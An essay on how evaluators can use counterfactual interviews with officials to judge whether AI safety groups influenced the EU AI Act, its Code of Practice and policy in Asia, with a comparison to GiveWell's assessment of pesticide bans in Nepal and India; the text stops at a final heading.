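# Asking European and Asian officials whether AI safety groups changed policy

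## What a counterfactual interview asks

In a counterfactual interview, a researcher asks someone who took part in a decision whether and how it would have differed without a particular input. Evaluators and funders use these interviews to judge organisations that try to change policy, including AI safety groups. These groups are non-profits, institutes and networks that try to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, in part by advising officials in places such as Brussels, Paris, Tokyo and Seoul.

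An evaluator in Brussels might ask an official whether the EU's AI Act would still require companies to test their most powerful models if a certain group had not proposed it. The Act's *Article 55* applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning broadly capable models that could do damage across the EU market. These companies must evaluate the models and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. If the official answers only that the group "mattered", the evaluator learns very little.

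The evaluator wants to know the group's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. The OECD recommends that governments make the same comparison when they review their own regulations. Definitions of political influence often include it too. *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Betsill and Corell, 2001) holds that a non-governmental organisation has influence when it intentionally passes on information that changes what negotiators do. *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011) adopts a later version of that definition, which measures the change "from what would have occurred otherwise".

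If ten groups support a law and it passes, its passage alone doesn't show whether any one of them made a difference. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, an essay on choosing campaigns, distinguishes this counterfactual impact from success. It concludes that academic research has mostly studied how often policies succeed, leaving too little evidence to estimate what lobbying adds.

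### Four answers inside one "yes"

An official who agrees that the group mattered could mean that the policy would not exist without it. That would mean nobody else with the standing to get the testing duty into the text was going to propose it, and the group can claim credit for the duty's entire effect for as long as it stays in force.

The official could also mean that the duty would have come later without the group. The group's contribution is then acceleration, the time by which it brought the policy forward. If legislators would otherwise have added the duty in a revision three years later, the group's impact is three extra years of testing.

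Another official might be sure that the duty would have arrived on time without the group, but with different content. This answer is possible because Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify who must do the adversarial testing, and *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, allows both internal testing and independent external testing. The Code of Practice that spells out these duties is stricter. According to *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of company practice by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, companies that sign the code must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. A group could therefore have had a large effect on who does the testing without affecting whether companies test.

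The remaining possibility is that the group only made the duty more likely. Suppose the duty had a 50% chance of passing without the group and a 70% chance with it, so the group added 20 percentage points. Out of 100 such cases with the group involved, the duty would pass in 70, and in 50 of those it would have passed anyway, assuming the group's support never hurt the proposal. Once the duty has passed, the chance that it would not have passed without the group is therefore 20 in 70, or about 29%. An official could honestly say either that the group mattered or that the duty would probably have passed anyway.

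These answers can combine, since a group may have made it somewhat more likely that a stricter duty came sooner. They also depend on what "without the group" removes. If a second group had a near-identical proposal ready, removing only the first group's paper would change nothing, but removing every AI safety group might change a good deal. If the official has one of these scenarios in mind and the evaluator has the other, they will misunderstand each other without noticing.

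### Why evaluators turn to officials

An evaluator of a training course or a vaccine can compare people who received it with similar people who did not. White and Phillips (2012), who reviewed methods for finding causes when there are only a few cases, describe such a comparison group as the closest available stand-in for the world without the intervention. There is only one AI Act, so an evaluator cannot compare it with a version made without the group's involvement.

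Published drafts show when a phrase appeared, and consultation responses show who asked for it, but much of the advice government receives comes in meetings, calls and private memos. Elite interviews can help fill this gap. These are research interviews with people chosen for their position in a decision or their knowledge of it. Cairney, Williams and Head (2026), in *Interviewing policymaker elites*, point out that some of what senior policymakers know becomes public only long after the event, and that much of the rest never does unless a researcher gets access to them. *Why Do We Speak to Experts* (2023) separates "inside" experts, who make political decisions, from "outside" experts, who analyse them, and recommends interviewing both. Insiders are particularly useful for counterfactual questions because they know which alternatives were being considered. An official may remember that a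 rival draft had no testing duty, or that the minister had decided to include one before the group asked for a meeting.

Confidentiality makes this knowledge both scarce and hard to collect. Cairney and colleagues note that the secrecy of advice to ministers limits what civil servants can discuss, and that officials may offer only generalities to people they do not trust. Some will talk only to an interviewer they already know, or only if they are not recorded. Researchers then risk a "streetlight effect", in which they interview whoever is easiest to reach.

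A more basic objection is that the official may not know either. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argue that cause and effect in politics are so hard to trace that evaluating a single advocacy project is almost impossible. In 2010, after long and well-funded campaigns for both, the United States Congress passed health care reform but the Senate never brought a climate bill to the floor. The difference, they suggest, may have been mainly luck. They would rather have funders judge organisations over many years than judge individual campaigns, and they warn that insiders may hesitate to be frank with consultants hired by a foundation. Yet they also think that members of a policy network usually form reasonably accurate views of which peers do good work and whom policymakers take seriously. The objection is therefore strongest against sweeping questions,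 such as whether a law would exist at all. An official who drafted one paragraph is in a better position to explain why its wording changed.

### Three ways of measuring influence

Political scientists faced these problems long before AI lobbying began. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three difficulties that any method has to face, then sorts the methods political scientists have used into three types.

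One difficulty is that groups can influence policy in several ways. They can lobby policymakers directly, campaign to shift public opinion, or try to affect who gets to decide, for instance by influencing which member of the European Parliament steers a bill. Businesses also have influence because governments anticipate their decisions about where to invest. An official who sat in the meetings saw the direct lobbying, but may not know that a newspaper campaign had already changed the minister's mind.

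An AI safety group that faces opposing lobbying may fail to improve a text but still prevent a worse one, so an official who says "nothing changed" after the group's visit could be describing a success.

A group can also influence policy when an issue reaches the agenda, when legislators make the final decision, or when agencies carry it out. Dür gives the example of a directive that passes with hardly any lobbying because interest groups had shaped it before the European Commission proposed it. Rietig, who interviewed 21 government delegates about the 2009 UN climate negotiations, found that academics had the most influence before a country had fixed its position. At the end of those negotiations, heads of state set aside the long text that diplomats had prepared, and a small group of countries wrote the Copenhagen Accord instead. A delegate could therefore have said truthfully that an adviser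 changed the draft, even though that change had no effect on the outcome.

The most common of Dür's three methods is process tracing, which tests a causal claim by checking for evidence at each step between the supposed cause and the outcome. Maria Green Cowles, for example, credited the European Round Table of Industrialists with helping to bring about the Single European Act of 1986. Her evidence was the group's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. The method lets a researcher weigh rival explanations and press interviewees with awkward questions. But sources rarely cover every step, and a researcher who finds a gap may wrongly conclude that there was no influence. Researchers also have no agreed standard for measuring influence. In one case study, an oil shipping forum successfully opposed an EU compensation fund for pollution damage, but was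 judged not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought that a group that gets what it wants should be rated as more influential than that.

Attributed influence is a group's influence as rated by the group itself, other groups or informed observers, usually in a survey. Ratings are comparatively easy to collect and can cover every channel of influence at once. But they measure perceptions, which may differ from actual influence, and respondents can have reasons to slant their answers. In EU trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the influence of non-governmental organisations. Ratings also don't show what a group changed.

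The third method compares outcomes with what groups wanted. In one version, which Dür takes from work by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, the researcher places positions on a scale and calculates

influence = |g − s| − |g − f|

where g is the group's ideal outcome, s is the ministry's starting position and f is the final national position. If the group wants 10 and the ministry moves from 3 to 6, the group scores 7 − 4 = 3. This method can pick up lobbying that nobody observed, and it works on a large scale: Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) compiled the positions of more than a thousand organisations and other non-state actors on 70 EU legislative proposals, and found business less successful overall than citizen groups. Even so, an outcome can match a group's wishes by coincidence, and Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, showed that findings depend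 on which measure of success a researcher picks.

The formula also implicitly assumes that the ministry would have stayed at 3 without the group, so it credits the group with the ministry's whole movement towards it. But the ministry might have drifted to 5 by itself, in which case the group moved it by one point. A related technique compares how close two actors ended up to the final decision, and credits an actor with influence only if other causes do not explain the match. It still does not measure how far the actor moved the decision from where it would otherwise have been. When applied to the 1992 UN climate convention, it gave the United States substantially less influence than the EU or Japan. Dür suspected that this was because the technique penalises actors with extreme positions, however far they pull the result.

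A counterfactual interview asks an official to supply the missing number. In form it belongs with process tracing, for which Tansey's *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (2007) treats elite interviews as a way of collecting data. But its central answer is attributed influence, because it is one participant's judgement about cause. In *Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods*, Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt (2025) advise interviewers to ask people what they did, what they intended and how they perceived the other side, and not to invite their theories about what caused what. White and Phillips say that asking the people a programme is meant to help directly about attribution has little value, if any.

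One interview can include both kinds of question. The answer to "What did the draft contain before you read the group's paper?" is a fact that documents might confirm, but the answer to "Would the duty be there without them?" is a judgement that no document can settle. Dür describes an instrument that combines a group's view of its own influence, the views of other key players and the researcher's process tracing. The official's judgement belongs among the views of other key players. Dür also notes that the methods can disagree, and gives no general rule for resolving the disagreement.

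### Three distortions

Anything that bends the official's memory or candour goes straight into that judgement.

Courtesy bias is the tendency to give an answer that will please the interviewer or the organisation discussed. White and Phillips single out interviews about an agency's influence as likely to produce it. The bias leads interviewees to give the group more credit.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable or inevitable than it seemed beforehand. Dür mentions a closely related tendency, imposing present knowledge on memories of the past, as one reason interviewees misreport without meaning to. Hindsight bias lowers officials' estimates of how much AI safety groups changed policy, because a testing duty that is now law starts to seem as if it was always going to pass.

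Reluctance to credit outsiders is the habit of presenting a decision as the government's own work. Dür quotes a survey of interest group research which found that policymakers deny outside influence as loudly as groups claim it. This reluctance also leads officials to understate a group's influence, and it can do so even when they remember the group's memo well.

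## What officials have said about AI safety groups so far

Several people who drafted or negotiated the EU's AI Act have talked publicly about how it took shape. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, praised an AI safety group by name. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the European Commission, later complained that alarm about AI had produced a rushed law. These remarks show how some insiders saw the debate, but not what the Act would have contained without AI safety groups. There appears to be no English-language study in which officials were systematically asked that question about any such group.

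### How the rules for general-purpose AI took shape

Most of the remarks concern the general-purpose AI rules, meaning the duties in the Act and the Code of Practice. The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no such rules. It sorted AI systems by use, so software that screens job applicants could face strict duties while a spam filter would not. This scheme did not fit a single model that could do both jobs and thousands of others.

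Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, traces the changes that followed. Risto Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), so this is a participant's account. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council of member states, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. Under its draft, putting such a system on the market would not by itself have made it subject to the Act. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed duties for the builders of these systems. By late 2022 the member states had agreed on a version of those duties. Parliament added a tiered regime for "foundation models" in June 2023, and negotiators merged the two texts that December.

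The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A group could therefore claim credit for the decision in 2022 to cover general-purpose AI at all, for the tiers that Parliament introduced in 2023, or for helping the rules survive resistance from France, Germany and Italy later that year. Few people were present for all of these decisions. Zenner worked in Parliament and Mazzini in the Commission, but the French proposal came from officials in the Council, who are best placed to explain it.

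### What the groups claim

From an early stage, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose AI. Its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, lists a position paper from August 2021 and mentions feedback on the white paper that preceded the Commission's proposal. In *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, FLI says its aim for the law is to regulate general-purpose models. The 2021 paper is better evidence of what FLI wanted before the law was settled, because the register entry dates from June 2024, when the text was already final, and is weak evidence on its own.

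FLI made its boldest public claim midway through the negotiations. In *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) announced under the headline "France backs major FLI position" that the French presidency wanted to bring general-purpose systems into the Act. The French text would have required builders to show adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep a risk management system. Jones added that FLI had argued for the change since the first draft, and that "just prior to this development" it had held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants.

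Jones does not say that the workshop helped to produce the French text, and the workshop by itself explains little. The assistants worked for members of Parliament, while the text came from the Council. Someone may have passed the argument from one institution to the other, or FLI may have spoken to French officials separately. An evaluator would learn more by asking who in the French presidency first suggested the change and what that person had read by then.

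The Future of Life Institute's other claims are more modest. When two parliamentary committees approved a text that covered general-purpose AI, the institute told its newsletter readers that this was "in line with our 2021 position paper". Its *2024 in Review* (2024) counts the finished Act among the year's "greatest hits" and mentions "years of work", but doesn't specify what that work changed. Uuk's author biography goes a little further and says he "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

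These claims of success show that FLI asked for something early and later got much of it, but none of them describes the Act that legislators would have passed without the group. Uuk's own history makes a strong claim of credit harder to defend. He writes that FLI "and other stakeholders" warned about the gap in 2021, and that ChatGPT later made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". If others gave the same warning and a product launch supplied the political pressure, FLI's absence might have changed less than the match between its paper and the law suggests. Uuk deserves credit for including both facts, since omitting them would have made his employer look more important.

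*TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024), published by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, urged governments and Parliament to approve the agreed text. It argued that without the Act, citizens would wait at least two more years for protection, because a new law would take that long. This is an estimate of the law's effect, not the group's, and the group took no credit for the text. An evaluator could still use the figure to estimate how much a group sped up policy. If an official said that general-purpose AI would otherwise have gone into a separate law, two years would be a first guess at the delay, though the figure is itself a guess by an advocate campaigning against delay.

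### What the negotiators have said

In November 2022 Politico published an article about FLI's lobbying in Brussels, and the Armenian news site NEWS.am summarised it. According to the summary, FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act, Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to FLI, and most people agreed that the group had been effective. FLI had only three staff in Brussels at the time, in an office that had opened in mid-2021.

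The official named in the article is Zenner, who advises Axel Voss, a centre-right member of Parliament. He said of FLI, "They're rather pragmatic and they have legal and technical expertise." He also found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology", but thought they raised many good points. He probably did not volunteer the praise, since Politico was writing about FLI and a reporter had presumably asked him about the group.

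Zenner's criticism makes it less likely that he was only being polite. He was also speaking before anyone knew how the Act would turn out, so hindsight could not have biased the remark. But he praised the quality of FLI's advice, and an official can find an adviser's points good and still write the amendment he had already planned. He also made the remark before Parliament settled its position on foundation models, so he could not have been describing FLI's part in that decision.

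Zenner also discussed the finished Act in *AI Act in progress*, where Sickinghe, a lawyer, asked him about its main accomplishments. Zenner answered that it had drawn on work by the OECD and on an open process involving industry, society and academia. He did not mention FLI or any other AI safety group. That omission is not evidence that these groups had no influence, because Sickinghe asked about deepfakes, copyright and the difficulties companies would face, not about who had influenced the text.

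Politico also reported that by November 2022 Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Parliament and one of the two who steered the bill, was pushing for a broader ban on manipulative AI than the Commission had proposed. The Commission's version covered AI that manipulates people through "subliminal" methods, and Mark Brakel, FLI's director of European policy, thought that word would create loopholes. The final Act prohibits both manipulative and subliminal systems, as The Future Society noted when it endorsed the text, so FLI again got what it wanted.

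Yet the story reports only what Tudorache was doing and includes no statement from him about why. He might have changed his mind after reading FLI's paper, or he might equally have disliked the word "subliminal" from the start and welcomed a group that agreed with him. To find out, an interviewer could ask when he first decided to widen the ban, then check that date against his office's drafts and the first meeting with FLI. The manipulation ban might be a better test case than the rules for general-purpose AI, because it depends on a few words and most of the work on it took place before ChatGPT changed the debate.

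Laura Caroli would be another valuable witness. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, describes her as the lead technical negotiator for Brando Benifei, who steered the bill alongside Tudorache. She and Kilian Gross, a head of unit at the Commission, were listed as speakers at *Made in Europe*, a Future of Life Institute (FLI) event. The invitation described the Act as a milestone already reached and looked ahead to enforcement. The speaker list is evidence that FLI could bring senior officials to its events, but a discussion held after the negotiations could not have changed their outcome.

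Mazzini is the most critical of these insiders. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he recalls that some policymakers struggled to tell automation from intelligence, while others "focused disproportionately on extreme, hypothetical risks". He says Parliament and the Council kept adding obligations instead of refining existing ones. He names no AI safety group and does not explain where the policymakers' worries came from.

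He discussed this again in a September 2025 interview with the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. According to *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent blog post that relays the interview, ChatGPT appeared when the Council was a week from finalising its draft, creating "enormous time pressure" and feeding "apocalyptic scenarios". Parliament's and the Commission's terms were both ending, so legislators added a new section on general-purpose AI to an almost finished law when they could have started a separate, more careful process.

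The post also mentions FLI's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but does not make clear whether Mazzini brought it up or the blog added it. If Mazzini did, an insider was attributing influence to an AI safety group without meaning it as a compliment. FLI would have had that influence by alarming the public and politicians, rather than by meeting with negotiators. It would not have achieved what it asked for, since legislators wrote rules and no pause followed. An evaluator who asked officials only about FLI's lobbying would miss this kind of influence.

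A second retelling of the same interview shows the risk of relying on secondhand reports of what an official said. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon writes that many in the EU "freaked out" over a ChatGPT model launched in early 2024, and that lawmakers then rushed to add new sections. But negotiators had already agreed the rules by then. Erixon's mistake doesn't discredit Mazzini, but an evaluator who relied on that date would get the order of events wrong.

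### Would the rules have come anyway?

Mazzini wants the EU to halt the Act or change it substantially, so he has a reason to describe its origins as a panic. Uuk defends the Act and argues in his article that the EU adapted well. Yet both say that ChatGPT made general-purpose AI politically urgent, which makes that claim more believable than if only one of them had made it. Zenner's recollections fit it too, since he told Sickinghe that negotiators had no time to discuss copyright or deepfakes in depth.

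However, ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, when the French proposal was six months old and the Council was about to adopt a position that already included duties for general-purpose systems. ChatGPT therefore cannot explain this first stage, though it could have changed the second, when Parliament designed a stricter and more detailed regime.

The argument for FLI's importance is therefore different at each stage. In 2023, FLI was one of many groups that wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. Researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere published a brief insisting that legislators must not exempt these models, and more than 50 organisations and individuals signed it. The researchers worked for organisations outside the AI safety movement, and they would presumably have made their case to Parliament even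 if FLI had disappeared at the start of that year.

But the brief cannot have influenced France's 2022 proposal, because it praises as a good model the definition in the Council's position, which came later. Other stakeholders who raised the gap in the 2021 consultation could have prompted the proposal, or officials may have noticed the gap themselves. To find out whether FLI made a difference, an interviewer should ask most closely about the months between August 2021, when FLI submitted its position paper, and May 2022, when France made its proposal. Fewer stakeholders were raising the gap then, so one group could more plausibly have mattered.

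AI safety groups could also have affected what the rules said, even if other people would have got the rules included without them. *AI Safety* (2024) looks for this effect in the law's wording. In the April 2021 draft, "safety" usually appeared next to health and fundamental rights, or described components that keep a product from injuring someone. By December 2023, the paper argues, the word referred more to the AI itself than to the people it might harm. The paper attributes this shift to a "latent influence" of enthusiasm for AI safety.

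The change in wording suggests that AI safety groups may have had some influence, since they would be expected to encourage a focus on the model's own dangers, but it does not show who was responsible. During the same 32 months, ChatGPT was released and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took part in a public argument about extinction. The paper also treats the 2021 draft as predating the excitement over AI safety, although FLI had already commented on the Commission's white paper by then. An official who remembered why a particular sentence changed could supply the reason, which a comparison of drafts does not show.

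Researchers have interviewed insiders about the Act, but to answer other questions. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), for instance, draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 stakeholders. The participants mostly supported the Act's aims and worried about how it would work in practice. The study's purpose was to find ways to simplify the law, so it did not test who had shaped it. It does suggest that a small interview study about influence would be feasible.

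### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the law. More than twenty had signed by July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Uuk notes that nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in the drafting. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups that wrote the text. Commission staff may know little about why a given sentence changed, so evaluators would need to interview the chairs as well. With so many participants, the chairs may have received the same suggestion dozens of times and be unable to say whose version they adopted.

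Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders about industry's influence on the code and concludes that large technology companies succeeded in weakening it. The organisation campaigns against corporate influence in EU policymaking, so it was looking for this result, but it also obtained documents. In one confidential paper from early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The claim that lobbying weakened the code implies that the final version would have been stricter without the companies.

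Some legislators have made a similar complaint in public. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that lawmakers who had helped to shape the Act feared the EU would water down its rules under pressure from American technology companies and the Trump administration. They were warning about influence that might occur, but their complaint and Mazzini's about alarmism suggest that officials are willing to talk about outside influence when they disapprove of it. Evaluators of AI safety groups may therefore learn something from officials who opposed those groups.

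An evaluator could test the influence of AI safety groups more precisely with the successive drafts of the code than with the Act. The Future Society, for instance, published recommendations in five areas for improving the third draft. The evaluator could compare that draft with the final code in each area, find the passages that changed in the direction the group wanted, and ask the responsible chair what prompted each change. If the chair said a passage had changed before the recommendations arrived, an internal draft might confirm it.

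### Paris

France's position on general-purpose AI reversed between 2022 and 2023. In May 2022, as chair of the Council, it proposed bringing these systems under the Act. By autumn 2023, it was among the governments resisting strict duties on the companies that build them. If a French official said that an AI safety group had "influenced France's position", they would need to explain whether the group had helped bring about the first position or softened the second. The 2022 proposal also may not have been purely French, because the chair is supposed to broker agreement among all the member states.

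Lobby watchdogs credit companies with the reversal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that French, German and Italian officials met technology companies in October 2023 to discuss industrial cooperation. Afterwards Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that would include general-purpose AI. The three governments' opposition then disrupted the final negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later argued that two start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had "tipped the scales" through privileged access to their governments. It also calculated that 78% of the meetings that high-level Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests.

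There is good evidence of access to officials, but weaker evidence that this access changed policy. Habeck did not say that a company had persuaded him, and a minister responsible for the economy might favour light regulation without being asked. The reasoning is much the same as in FLI's newsletter, where an organisation wanted something, spoke to people in the institutions, and saw a government adopt its position. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for Mistral or FLI should accept it for the other. Both cases lack an official's account of what the government was planning before the meetings.

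The duties for general-purpose AI survived the dispute, and AI safety groups may have helped to defend them. To find out, an evaluator could ask French negotiators how weak a text they expected to get and why they accepted a stronger one. The reason might be unrelated to AI safety groups, such as Parliament refusing to give way or the three governments being less united than they looked.

France also hosted an international AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It ended with a non-binding declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Before the summit, FLI published recommendations on understanding risks, international cooperation and technical standards, and The Future Society ran an open consultation whose first part drew on 84 experts. Both are records of advice, and to show that either had an effect, an evaluator would need to know what was on the French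 organisers' agenda before they received the advice and whether anything changed afterwards.

Paris-based groups may have given the organisers similar advice, so the question would have to cover them too. These groups include the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) and SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk.

### Tokyo and Seoul

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025 and now in force, creates a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. Under the law, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy but are not fined if they refuse. The government had already set up the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024 to work on ways of testing AI and publish guidance. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce the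 risks. South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute.

An evaluator in Seoul could ask much the same question as in Brussels, which is whether the law would include the duty for the largest systems if a certain group had not argued for it. That question would make little sense in Tokyo, because the law there contains no comparable duty. The evaluator would have to ask about smaller things, such as a passage in the institute's guidance, or about whether the government founded the institute earlier than it otherwise would have.

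Foreign examples complicate officials' answers in Tokyo and Seoul. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and South Korea co-hosted an international AI summit in May 2024. An official might reasonably say that the government created an institute because its allies had done so. An AI safety group might still have had influence by working on the allies first, but the official would be unlikely to know. The evaluator would also have to specify whether the question covers regional groups, such as AI Safety Asia, or only domestic ones. Accounts from Brussels cannot replace interviews with the Japanese and Korean officials who worked on these policies.

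## Evaluations that asked officials directly: Nepal and Malawi

In 2020 GiveWell, a US organisation that recommends charities to donors, had to judge whether the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, a small research centre in Edinburgh, had changed the law in Nepal. The centre helps governments identify the pesticides most often used in suicides so that regulators can ban them. It had started work with a $1.3 million grant that GiveWell recommended in 2017, and was now a candidate for about $7 million more. GiveWell's staff interviewed Dilli Ram Sharma, who had chaired the government committee that recommended two such bans. GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* (2021), the published case for the new grant, quotes the interview notes at length, so readers can compare the official's evidence with GiveWell's conclusions.

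### Two bans in Nepal

The Centre and its Nepali partners collected data from ten referral hospitals and the country's two forensic toxicology laboratories, according to a conference abstract, *Identification and regulation of highly hazardous pesticides in Nepal* (2024). Dichlorvos and aluminium phosphide accounted for about 55% of pesticide suicides in the Centre's data. Sharma's committee, whose members included a health ministry division and an industry association, took the case for banning them to a pesticide board, which had the final say. Sharma asked for someone from the Centre to help present the case, and the board agreed unanimously.

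Nepal banned dichlorvos outright in 2019, but only one form of aluminium phosphide. Sharma told GiveWell that regulators limited the second ban because of information from the Centre about the other forms. This is useful evidence that the Centre influenced the content of the rule, because an evaluator can compare its advice with the text. But Nepal could have copied India, which had restricted the same form two decades earlier.

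Sharma also said that before the Centre got involved, pesticide suicide was not a major focus for Nepal and it was not known which pesticides people used most.

### What Sharma reported and what GiveWell inferred

Both statements describe the situation before the Centre arrived. Sharma was well placed to report it, since any such data should have reached his committee. GiveWell then concluded, with 95% confidence by its own estimate, that Nepal would not have banned the two products without the Centre. To infer this from the earlier situation, GiveWell had to assume that nobody else would have supplied the missing data and that the board would not have banned the products for some other reason.

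The baseline needs a small correction, because doctors had already published part of the answer. *Suicide by pesticide ingestion in Nepal and the impact of pesticide regulation* (Utyasheva, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 50 earlier publications on poisoning in Nepal. In the studies that identified the organophosphate insecticide involved, dichlorvos was one of the two most common. These findings had not reached the regulator. In AOL's *How Nepal turned the tide on ‘pesticide poisoning’*, Michael Eddleston, the Centre's director, gives as a reason that health and agriculture ministries often work in silos.

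A regulator who had read those studies might still not have known which pesticides were responsible. Most of the studies did not name the exact product, and the one they named most often was methyl parathion, which Nepal had banned in 2006. The Centre's laboratory data suggested that methyl parathion was no longer a significant problem. Gamini Manuweera, Sri Lanka's former pesticide registrar, described a similar gap in 2016, recalling that his office knew roughly how many people were poisoned but not by which chemicals. Sharma's account is therefore believable, provided "not known" means "not known to the regulators".

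If the Centre had not told officials about the problem, someone else might eventually have done so. Sharma said that the Centre was the only non-governmental organisation working on pesticide suicide in Nepal, and that a local doctor was running a small study in one hospital. AOL describes another doctor, Rakesh Ghimire, who began to think about restricting pesticides after a patient died in 2011 and later campaigned for bans. It is hard to say what Ghimire would have achieved without the Centre, because he went on to publish with its staff, but he had the motive and expertise to raise the problem.

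The assumption that the board had no other reason to act is weaker, at least for dichlorvos. Nepal had banned 16 pesticides before 2019, and in 2019 it banned six others along with the two that the Centre had targeted. Utyasheva and colleagues list the official reason for each ban, and suicide was not the reason for any of those six. Two of them, carbofuran and triazophos, are in the same World Health Organization hazard class as dichlorvos. The board could have banned dichlorvos as a highly toxic insecticide, in that round or the next, without knowing anything about suicides. It had no such obvious reason to ban aluminium phosphide, because the hazard classification does not rate fumigants. GiveWell used 95% for both products, but that figure is easier to defend for aluminium phosphide.

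GiveWell's earlier forecasts also make the 95% figure look high. In *Considering policy advocacy organizations*, Elie Hassenfeld and James Snowden put the chance that Nepal would ban at least one of its three most commonly used suicide pesticides by July 2020 at 33% and 55%, assuming that the Centre would be working there. The arithmetic is the same as for the AI Act's testing duty. If the chance of a ban with the Centre was 55%, and such a ban had only a 5% chance of happening anyway, then the chance without the Centre was 5% of 55%, or less than 3%. That seems low for a country that was about to ban six other pesticides. The comparison is rough because the forecast and the 95% figure cover slightly different events.

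Both men made these forecasts in 2017, before hindsight bias could affect them. They did not publish a forecast of what would happen in Nepal without the Centre. Such a forecast would have given GiveWell a counterfactual estimate made before anyone knew the result. A funder of AI safety groups could record both forecasts, with and without the group's work, when it makes a grant.

### How far to trust the witness

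Sharma had ties to the Centre, so he was not a neutral observer. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor Michael Eddleston, June 19, 2019* (2019) calls him a longtime official and "partner of CPSP" (the Centre), and credits him with advancing the ban on dichlorvos. The 2021 paper on pesticide regulation, published six months after his interview, lists the Centre as his affiliation. He may not have worked for it when GiveWell spoke to him, but courtesy bias is an obvious concern.

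On one point, though, Sharma gave the Centre less credit than an earlier account had. According to the 2019 notes, Nepal banned both dichlorvos and triazophos as a result of discussions with the Centre. Sharma told GiveWell that the triazophos ban had nothing to do with the Centre's work on suicide, and the official list of reasons supports him. The 2024 conference abstract credits the Centre's study more broadly, with helping Nepal regulate all eight pesticides. If Sharma had only wanted to please, he probably would not have volunteered the narrowest of these accounts.

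Sharma may have had another reason to say that nobody knew, since regulators can more easily defend a failure to act on a danger if they were unaware of it. He later told a journalist that the study "opened our eyes", which is consistent with his earlier account but doesn't independently confirm it. A second member of the board, perhaps from the industry association, could have said whether dichlorvos was already on a list for removal.

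The dates also need checking. GiveWell writes that Nepal deregistered both products in February 2019, but according to its notes from that June, the Centre was still hoping to begin discussions about aluminium phosphide. Utyasheva and colleagues date the import ban to 4 August. The conflicting dates do not undermine the Centre's claim and may help it, since a later decision on aluminium phosphide would have left more time for the Centre's data to influence it. But an evaluator would need the board's minutes to establish which arguments came before each decision.

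### India

GiveWell thought the Centre had much less influence in India. The Indian government banned 12 pesticides in 2018 and planned to ban six more in 2020, including some that were often used in suicides. The Centre had submitted a document on suicide prevention to the committee considering the bans. The Centre believed it had contributed, because civil society groups had asked it to present evidence and the decisions came shortly afterwards. GiveWell thought India would probably have banned the products anyway.

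The timing supports GiveWell, because efforts to ban these pesticides in India were under way before the Centre received its 2017 grant. ASHA, an Indian network of farmers, scientists and consumer organisations, says the government set up an expert committee on the pesticides in 2013 and regulators first considered its report in December 2015. The committee recommended banning 18 products, the same number that India had banned or scheduled by early 2020. Before the grant, other organisations had also given the government a list of about 100 pesticides to ban.

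GiveWell lists no interview with an Indian official. It could see without one that the proposal predated the Centre, but an interview could have helped show whether the Centre sped up the bans. More than two years passed between the regulators' first look at the report and the 2018 bans, and the other six took even longer. India would probably have banned the products anyway, but the Centre's document might have shortened the wait.

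### Where the nine years came from

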